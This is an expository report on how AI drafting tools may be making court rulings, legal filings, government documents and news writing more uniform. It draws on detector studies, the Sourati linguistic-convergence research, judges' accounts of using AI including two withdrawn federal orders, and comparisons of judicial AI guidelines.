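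The highest American score was 10 percent, for *Military Review*, a US Army journal whose essays discuss doctrine and operations. News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, scored 8 percent, but only 13 documents from 2026 were available, so the margin of error runs from 0 to 20 percent. The researchers found no sign of AI writing in the *Federal Register*, where the US government publishes its rules and notices, or in news from the White House science office. The *Federal Register* result covers 86 documents from 2026, all of which mention AI, and the White House result covers five.

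This is mildly reassuring, because the *Federal Register* is the closest match to the order in the protest example. But many people work on a rule and it has to follow fixed forms, both of which could remove the traces of an early AI draft. The most important document would be the ministry lawyer's advice on whether the order is lawful. Governments rarely publish such advice, so outsiders usually can't run a detector on it.

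In China, the score was 13 percent for the internet regulator and 11 percent for the science ministry. The regulator's series mixes binding rules with news and commentary, so its score doesn't show that a model is writing the rules. One document that Pangram flagged in full, for example, is an essay praising new digital services for foreign visitors. There are few independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text.

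A broader sample suggests low use on American government websites. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) applied the open version of Pangram to almost half a million web pages. In January 2026 it flagged about 9 percent of pages on .com addresses and 0.8 percent on .gov addresses. The .gov figure is about five pages out of 669, compared with about two out of 445 in January 2021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many government pages are also years old, so a recent change in how officials write would be slow to appear in the sample.

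### Court documents

Published rulings are easy to collect, and researchers have begun to test them for AI-generated text. Atkinson and O'Bryan mention that Denain of Epoch AI extended this kind of analysis to US federal court opinions in March 2026, but give no figure for the courts. In the Pakistani trial, a detector classified 15 percent of the text in the control group's rulings as AI-generated. American rulings might well score lower, since many US judges forbid or discourage AI in their chambers.

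Better figures exist for the documents people file in court. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Pro Se Automation*, ran Pangram on a random sample of 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts between 2019 and 2026. According to The Decoder, it flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18.0 percent from early 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

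These documents matter even to a judge who doesn't use AI, because American and English courts mostly decide the points that the parties raise. If the complaint against the protest order never argues that the minister lacked the power to make it, the judge may never rule on that question, since the ministry's lawyer has no reason to raise it. An assistant used by litigants could therefore narrow what courts consider.

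AI could equally widen the range of arguments that courts hear. Many people who write complaints with AI have no lawyer, and without help they might have missed the best argument or not sued at all. A complaint that uses five possible grounds of challenge listed by a model gives the court more to consider than a letter that only expresses anger. Counting flagged complaints can't show whether AI widens or narrows the range overall. That would require comparing the legal grounds in complaints written with and without AI.

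### Whether published texts have become more alike

The detector results limit how much convergence to expect so far. If 9.1 percent of newspaper articles contain AI text, both articles in a random pair will contain it about 0.8 percent of the time. Even if all the articles with AI text were nearly identical, the average similarity between newspaper articles would barely change. Convergence could be much stronger where use is heavy. At Boone, Pangram flagged 67.7 percent of science and technology articles, so both articles in a random pair of these would contain AI text about 46 percent of the time.

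In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked directly for convergence. This is the analysis of 880,000 texts mentioned earlier, in which AI rewriting made style more uniform but left content alone. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. Most of the texts come from three collections: 379,583 local news articles from the American website Patch, 318,490 stories from the discussion site Reddit, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. Patch is useful here because it has nearly 20,000 contributors and edits them less than a large newspaper would.

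For each text, the researchers calculated five measures of complexity, such as the proportion of different words and the average distance between grammatically connected words. They then measured how much the texts of each month varied. If some contributors write plainly and others elaborately, the variance is high, and it falls if everyone settles on the same level. To test whether ChatGPT's release changed the trend, they fitted this equation:

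variance = a + b × Time + c × Onset + d × Post

Time counts from the start of the data. Onset is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so c measures a sudden change. Post counts the time since the release, so d measures a gradual change beyond the earlier trend.

Variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. In the Reddit stories and the scientific abstracts, it showed no significant sudden change but declined faster afterwards. One would expect this pattern if writers adopted AI gradually, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike before the release. At Patch, variance had been rising slightly. It dropped sharply at the release and then kept falling slowly, though this later decline was only just statistically significant.

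The sudden drop at Patch is hard to attribute to AI. Few local contributors could have changed how they write within weeks of the release, and a change in the mix of articles on the site could also have caused the drop. Sourati and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI text might have influenced people who didn't use the tools, but that would take even longer. The Patch data end in November 2023, only a year after the release.

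The researchers also tested whether the monthly share of AI-written texts helped predict later changes in variance, beyond what past variance alone predicted. It did for the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not for Patch. They think editorial standards may have protected the news articles. But the Patch test used 20 months of past values from a series of only 71 months, which left very little data to detect a link. The result is therefore poor evidence either way about whether AI affected local news.

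A controlled test gave clearer results. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. In most combinations of model and request, the variance in complexity fell significantly, by 21 to 50 percent. The exceptions included Llama 3 correcting the grammar of the abstracts, where the variance rose, though not significantly.

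The finding that content survives comes from the same kind of rewriting, this time including 1,000 Patch articles. The researchers compared the embedding of each original with that of its rewritten version, and 87 percent of the pairs scored above 0.95 for similarity. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated the two versions almost identical in meaning. The finding therefore applies to old texts that models rewrote on request, not to the content of news published after 2022.

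This result can be reconciled with the experiment on student essays, where models' revisions changed the meaning and even reversed one student's reason. A reversed reason may be only one sentence in a long essay, so the embedding of the whole text hardly changes. Sourati and colleagues also compared each text only with its own rewritten version. If a model shifts most texts slightly in the same direction, as in the essay experiment, each text can stay close to its original while the whole collection shifts.

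The requests also differed. Rephrasing a finished story seldom requires changing the plot, whereas the essays changed more when the prompt also included an expert's comments asking for better arguments. A judge who asks only for clearer prose is in roughly the situation that Sourati and colleagues tested, and can expect the content to stay nearly the same, apart from an occasional serious error. Their result does not support the same expectation for an official who asks for a first draft.

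The researchers also tested whether AI rewriting makes it harder to infer a writer's characteristics. They trained software to predict these characteristics from original texts, then applied it to versions that models had rewritten. In one collection, of speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, the software's score for predicting a speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing would score 0.49, so the rewriting removed about two-fifths of the software's advantage over guessing. The software also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often after the rewriting.

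This apparent convergence between political opponents may be mostly stylistic. Some of the speeches could date from as early as the 1870s, and a modern rewrite might resemble one party's speeches because it sounds recent. The researchers also report that some links between word choice and personality disappeared, but several of these changes are tiny. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for instance, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, so it lost statistical significance but did not disappear.

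Ansari and colleagues report more uniform style in newspapers too. Local and major papers differed by nearly 12 points on a measure of vocabulary in human-written opinion paragraphs, but by 2 points in AI-generated ones. The AI paragraphs also named fewer people and groups, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that AI-generated arguments use general terms. However, the comparison uses only about 600 paragraphs, which the researchers chose because GPTZero had classified them most confidently. This selection probably exaggerates the contrast between human and AI writing.

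### Measuring arguments instead of wording

Neither group of researchers counted arguments. If every Patch reporter stopped asking who had authorized a police operation but kept their sentences as varied as before, Sourati and colleagues' measures would give the same result. Researchers could test reasoning more directly by choosing a recurring question, such as whether a police order is lawful, and recording which grounds each ruling considers, before and after assistants became common. They could then do the same for newspaper editorials and government statements about the same orders, to see whether all three leave out the same grounds.

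Such a test needs many rulings. Suppose the share of rulings on police orders that consider legal power falls from 50 to 40 percent. Researchers would need about 390 rulings from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. Now suppose that only 22 percent of judges use an assistant regularly, and that the share falls from 50 to 30 percent in their rulings but stays at 50 percent in their colleagues' rulings. The overall share then drops only to 45.6 percent, and researchers would need about 2,000 rulings from each period for the same chance of detecting the fall. Researchers who look only at the average for all judges could for years miss a serious effect on the judges who use AI.

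Comparing judges within the same court would be more efficient. In Jaitley and colleagues' survey, about a third of the responding judges permit AI in their chambers, and a fifth prohibit it. Many US federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so over time the two groups receive similar cases. If the judges who permit AI began to give fewer grounds, or the same grounds more often, and those who prohibit it did not, a change in the law would be an unlikely explanation.

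## Reported cases, judges' warnings and rules on AI drafting

A detector can flag a paragraph of a ruling as possibly AI-written, but only the people in the judge's chambers know at what stage they used the assistant and what it replaced. Several judges have described this publicly, two of them at a US senator's request.

### Judges who decide first and draft afterwards

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas for more than 20 years, co-wrote the survey of federal judges described earlier. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), a *Washington Post* report, describes how he uses AI. Before a hearing, he has an AI tool turn the court filings into a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling,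 but only after he has decided the case.

In 2023, Colin Birss similarly asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the paragraph into a judgment. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, quotes his explanation that he knew the answer because he had been about to write that paragraph himself. A judge who knows the answer will probably notice a false statement, but a missing exception is harder to notice because the paragraph reads just as well without it.

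Deciding first also protects Rodriguez's independence less than it seems to, because the tool has already helped him prepare. In an age discrimination case, he told the *Post*, he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. The tool might miss a remark that looks harmless until it is read beside a later dismissal. But the employee's lawyer has every reason to find that remark, and Rodriguez says he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes". When he uses it that way, it mostly adds to what he would have seen.

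Writing an opinion can also change the decision. Judges sometimes find that a planned opinion "will not write", meaning that the reasons don't support the result, and they change the result. Re expects the same to happen with AI, so that a judge who only wanted help with the draft ends up with a different outcome or legal rule. It seems at least as likely that AI will prevent such changes, because a model can write a fluent defense of almost any result. A judge who would have got stuck on the minister's power to make the protest order might not get stuck when drafting with AI.

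Other judges start from the tool's text. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told the *Post* that he takes an AI draft and adds facts and case law to it. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks a product called Learned Hand for the controlling authorities on a subject. Its maker says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it. If a state's trial courts and its highest court both relied on it for research, an appeal would be a less independent review of the trial court's decision.

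### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Henry Wingate's order, which had paused a Mississippi law banning diversity programs in public schools, named parties who were not in the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). Julien Neals's opinion concerned a securities lawsuit in New Jersey. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and invented quotations among the errors in the two rulings.

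Both judges explained themselves in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had drafted the Mississippi order with the AI tool Perplexity. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research against the judge's spoken instructions. Both judges said staff had published an early draft by mistake, before anyone had done the usual review. The two cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a judge can check an AI draft, and better evidence that a review procedure can fail completely.

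Lawyers in both cases found the mistakes. In Mississippi, the state's side asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. In New Jersey, defense counsel wrote to the judge after 22 days. This is how a separate check should work, since the lawyers knew the cases and could compare the rulings with the sources. If a draft had instead left out an argument, there would have been no false quotation for them to find.

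Wingate maintains that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. He removed the first order from public view, but it survives as an exhibit to a motion, so a researcher could at least partly test this claim by comparing its reasons with those in the replacement.

Each judge then tightened the rules in his chambers. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attach printed copies of the cited cases. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting. Some AI remains even under a ban because, as Neals notes, ordinary research tools now include AI functions that users cannot avoid. Both judges' citation checkers also include AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and some law professors thought the courts would gain more by embracing AI.

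### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has openly consulted chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurer had refused to cover a landscaper for a claim about an in-ground trampoline, and the case raised the question of whether installing one is "landscaping". Newsom found no single test in dictionaries, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT what the word means and found the answer more sensible than he had expected, as Colorado Lawyer (2026) recounts. The chatbots he tried suggested that installing the trampoline did count, but the court ruled for the insurer, according to Carrier Management (2024).

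In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. His sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device, according to a passage by Newsom quoted in The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*. The robber had not touched the cashier, but the Eleventh Circuit stated that binding precedent controlled the outcome. In both cases, the court ruled against the answer the chatbots favored.

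Newsom found the agreement among the 30 answers reassuring and compared their small differences to those among people. But the three models learned from overlapping text, so their answers are not 30 independent reports of how people speak. When the errors in n answers have an average correlation of ρ, the answers are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, Newsom's 30 answers would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

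If many judges put the same question to the same models, some convergence would be welcome. A word's ordinary meaning is supposed to be the same in every courtroom, and a judge choosing among dictionaries can pick the most convenient definition. According to Sidle's summary in *The Use of Generative A.I. Technology in Judicial Decision-Making*, Newsom also argues that models take account of context and are open to anyone. This case for consistency depends on the models being right about ordinary usage. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's and found at best a moderate correlation. Courts that all relied on the models would make the same mistakes about how people speak.

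Judges might also fail to converge merely because chatbots answer inconsistently. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy objects that chatbots' answers shift with the tone of the question and over time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that some prompts about the trampoline produced an unqualified yes and others produced the opposite. Two judges could then rule differently because they worded a question differently, and each could cite a tidy explanation.

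The protest example shows how this could weaken the courts' check on government. In the real case behind it, the Court of Appeal held the government to the natural meaning of "serious" disruption. If a ministry lawyer had taken the definition from a chatbot, and the judges had later asked the same chatbot what "serious" ordinarily means, the definition would have passed easily because the judges would have been checking the chatbot's answer against another answer from the same chatbot.

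Newsom published his questions and the answers in an appendix, so the parties and other judges can repeat them and object, which makes a shared source much less dangerous. Colleagues do object, as in *Ross v. United States*, where the District of Columbia Court of Appeals considered whether everyone knows that leaving a dog in a hot car is harmful. Lawfare describes the three judges' different views of ChatGPT as evidence. Joshua Deahl, who dissented, had used it. Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected it as a guide to common knowledge. John Howard was optimistic about courts using such tools if they could resolve concerns about security and privacy.

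### A reading list and a prime minister's second opinion

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* both published a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had made it with AI for a syndication company that supplied both papers. The papers printed the same mistakes, a simple case of correlated error, without needing to use the same assistant. Syndication had linked them long before AI introduced this new kind of mistake.

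In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Those are good questions because they invite objections. But if an adviser had used ChatGPT to write the original proposal, a second opinion from ChatGPT would come from the same source. His remarks do not show whether this happened.

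The false claims from Copilot in the Birmingham football case went one step further, because a second public body relied on them.

These cases show that AI text has entered a court order, a newspaper page and a police recommendation while a named person was responsible for each. They cannot show how often this happens. The US courts' administrative office does not systematically track such incidents nationally, as its director acknowledged in a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). The reported cases are also skewed towards errors that readers can look up, such as an invented book or quotation, because nobody complains about an argument that no one thought of. In none of the cases did a court, a newspaper and a ministry miss the same flaw because they shared an assistant.

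### Two warnings about gradual change

Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court in England and Wales, fears that courts will come to depend on a few commercial systems that their owners control and update invisibly (Sharp, 2026, *Without Fear or Favour*). She describes a drift through "standardised prompts, standardised summaries, standardised risk scores, and eventually standardised dispositions" (case outcomes). Even before that point, she argues, an attractive phrase from a model could narrow a judge's own analysis without containing any mistake.

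The evidence is strongest for the start of this sequence. English judges already share a library of prompts, and their guidance accepts AI summaries. The American research on risk scores weighs against the later steps, since judges often departed from the scores. Sharp warns of standardized outcomes but gives no example of them. She also thinks it would be irresponsible for courts not to use AI. At the end of 2025, the Crown Court had 80,203 open cases, more than twice as many as in 2019.

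Earlier in the same speech, Sharp defends another kind of standardization, the Sentencing Council's guidelines, which make sentences more alike by design. The Council publishes draft guidelines for particular offenses, consults the public and then sets ranges that judges must follow unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. Anyone can read the guidelines. Her objection to AI is therefore mainly about control and visibility, and a court could meet much of it by inspecting its tools and keeping them on fixed versions. But inspection would not restore variety if every judge still used the same tool.

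One sentence in the speech is relevant to checks between institutions: "A model procured by the executive may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities." The agency that runs the courts in England and Wales belongs to the Ministry of Justice, so in a challenge to the protest order, the government would be the defendant and would also have bought the judge's AI assistant. Even without tampering, a tool that the ministry chose because it speeds up cases might give too little weight to a public hearing, as Sharp suggests of such tools in general.

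The 2026 Slaw column on AI-assisted judgments quotes Sharp's passage about drift, so the two warnings are not independent. It also argues that the common law, which judges build up case by case, develops because different judges reach their conclusions through different lines of reasoning. A judge who starts from a model's draft becomes its editor, and if many judges do this, later courts will have fewer lines of reasoning to choose from.

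Judges copied text long before AI, which is a serious objection to this argument. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld reasons in which only 47 of 368 paragraphs were in the trial judge's own words, according to another article in Slaw. The judge had taken most of the rest from the parties' submissions, and the Supreme Court held that a lack of originality is not in itself a flaw. But the parties are different in each case and have studied its facts, whereas judges who copy from one assistant take their reasoning from the same source every time.

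The column relies on experiments with essays, including studies where people's essays together contained two to eight times as much creative content as GPT-4's. Most judgments apply settled law, so their readers would not miss the creativity. The loss would matter in the few cases where a new argument changes the law for everyone. Those cases need rare arguments, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested were weakest on these. A reader of the column proposed tracking whether judges cite a smaller pool of authorities than they did before AI drafting. That would be easy to measure, but judges could keep citing many cases while asking fewer questions about them.

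### A prediction of variety and a case for uniformity

Richard Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, predicts nearly the opposite, that judicial writing will become livelier and more diverse. Many judges and clerks are competent writers with only one style, and an assistant can give them any voice they want. Weak writers gain most, which raises the minimum standard, and readers then reward opinions that are entertaining as well as clear. Re accepts that AI may also make writing more uniform, as judges imitate the most popular writers and follow fashions.

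This prediction is compatible with the warning in Slaw, because most of Re's examples concern style, and judges who write very differently can still frame an issue the same way. He is more cautious about arguments, saying that judges could use AI to find counterarguments and points the parties overlooked. Whether they do will depend on what they ask it for, as the experiments with requests for variety showed.

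The history Re cites also gives some reason for doubt. After US Supreme Court justices gained law clerks and laptops, their opinions tended to be longer, contain more citations and resemble one another more. This happened even though the clerks had their own views and the justices could have used the new tools to write more distinctively. Re also assumes that the differences between AI tools will matter less than having one at all. If so, choosing different products will not make judges much more varied.

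Jon Khan, a Canadian lawyer, thinks that judges' decisions already vary too much. He argues that most people accused of a crime in Canada face a "lottery", in which some get better results because of where they live or who decides their case. He wants decisions to be faster, more consistent and easier to read. His doctoral dissertation, Khan (2026), *Deliberate “Design”*, draws on a survey of more than 800 people and recommends standardization and better data about the courts. The column in Slaw calls his case for more standardized written reasons compelling, but says that lawyers and judges should choose the standards themselves.

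Standardizing the structure of reasons might even help prevent judges from all omitting the same issue. If every ruling on a government order had to include a heading for the source of the minister's power, a judge who skipped the question would leave a visible gap. But an assistant that filled in the heading with a stock sentence would hide that gap. Khan's proposal therefore works best if judges do the reasoning themselves and share only the outline.

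A reader's comment on Slaw's *Variability in Judgments* (2021) gives a Canadian example that did not involve AI. The reader recalls that spousal support awards used to be "all over the map" until two law professors led the development of advisory guidelines. Like the sentencing guidelines, these let lawyers on both sides see and dispute the standard that makes decisions alike.

### What the rules cover

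The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* compares rules for judges from ten countries outside Australia and identifies three common themes: delegation of decisions, disclosure and confidentiality. The possibility that judges will come to reason alike is not among them. In December 2025, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted a longer set of rules, the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*. These do not address that possibility either, but several of them affect how likely it is.

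| Who the rule covers | Main content | Effect on convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in Canada | No delegating decisions to a clerk or a program | Leaves research and drafting open |
| Courts in Council of Europe states | No delegating decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence; judges may refuse AI suggestions | Protects some independent reasoning |
| Judges in England and Wales | Check accuracy and protect confidential information; no general duty to disclose AI use | Small, mainly through the duty to read the underlying documents |
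| US federal courts (interim) | No delegating core functions; verify all output; consider disclosure | Small, mainly through extreme caution on novel questions |
| Judges in New South Wales | No generative AI for forming reasons, analyzing evidence, or editing or proofreading judgments | Large for drafting, small for research |
| British government departments | Transparency standard for algorithmic tools with significant public effect | Could reveal shared tools |
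| BBC journalists | AI only for tasks such as summaries, editing and translation, with human review | Limits AI's part in choosing stories and angles |

Canada's bar on delegation deals with responsibility, so it does not stop judges who have reached their own decisions from asking an AI assistant for the reasons. The European rule also covers legal reasoning. How much it restricts judges in practice depends on where reasoning is taken to begin, because the same guidelines allow AI to suggest case law and, in highly standardized procedures, to propose drafts.

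Other parts of the European guidelines would help keep judges independent of a shared tool. Judges do not have to explain why they depart from its suggestions, which removes one reason to follow them. The guidelines also warn of a "bubble effect", in which a judge trusts AI summaries so much that she stops consulting the original databases. Under the guidelines, courts should remain able to change providers and should prefer tools built for courts to general products. A court with its own tool would share less with the ministry, but the guidelines allow either the judiciary or another government body to control the infrastructure, so the two might still end up with the same system.

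CEPEJ also lists greater "decision consistency" among the measurable improvements that courts should expect from AI. That is a reasonable goal for people whose cases depend on which judge they get. But if every judge began to overlook the same ground of challenge, decisions would become more consistent too. A court that adopts this target would also need to check whether its decisions are correct.

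Disclosure rules could make convergence easier to detect. Under draft UNESCO guidelines, judges should put AI text in quotation marks and cite the tool, and Colombia requires judges to state which tools they used and how. Researchers could then compare the reasons in rulings written with and without AI, without needing software to detect AI text. Judges in England and Wales generally do not have to describe their preparatory work. Britain's transparency standard for government tools, which Sharp mentions among the existing safeguards, could show that two departments rely on the same system. It may not cover everyday drafting assistants, because it concerns tools with a significant effect on the public.

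Victoria's courts had issued no guidance for judges on AI when the Victorian Law Reform Commission made its comparison, and the state's Supreme Court had no plans to issue any. The commission recommends guidelines that ban AI from judicial decision-making but allow supportive uses. Since November 2024, neighboring New South Wales has barred its judges from using generative AI even to proofread a judgment, though they may use it for research if they verify the results. If Victorian judges adopt the supportive uses, researchers could compare the two states' rulings on similar questions to see whether the range of arguments narrows in only one of them.
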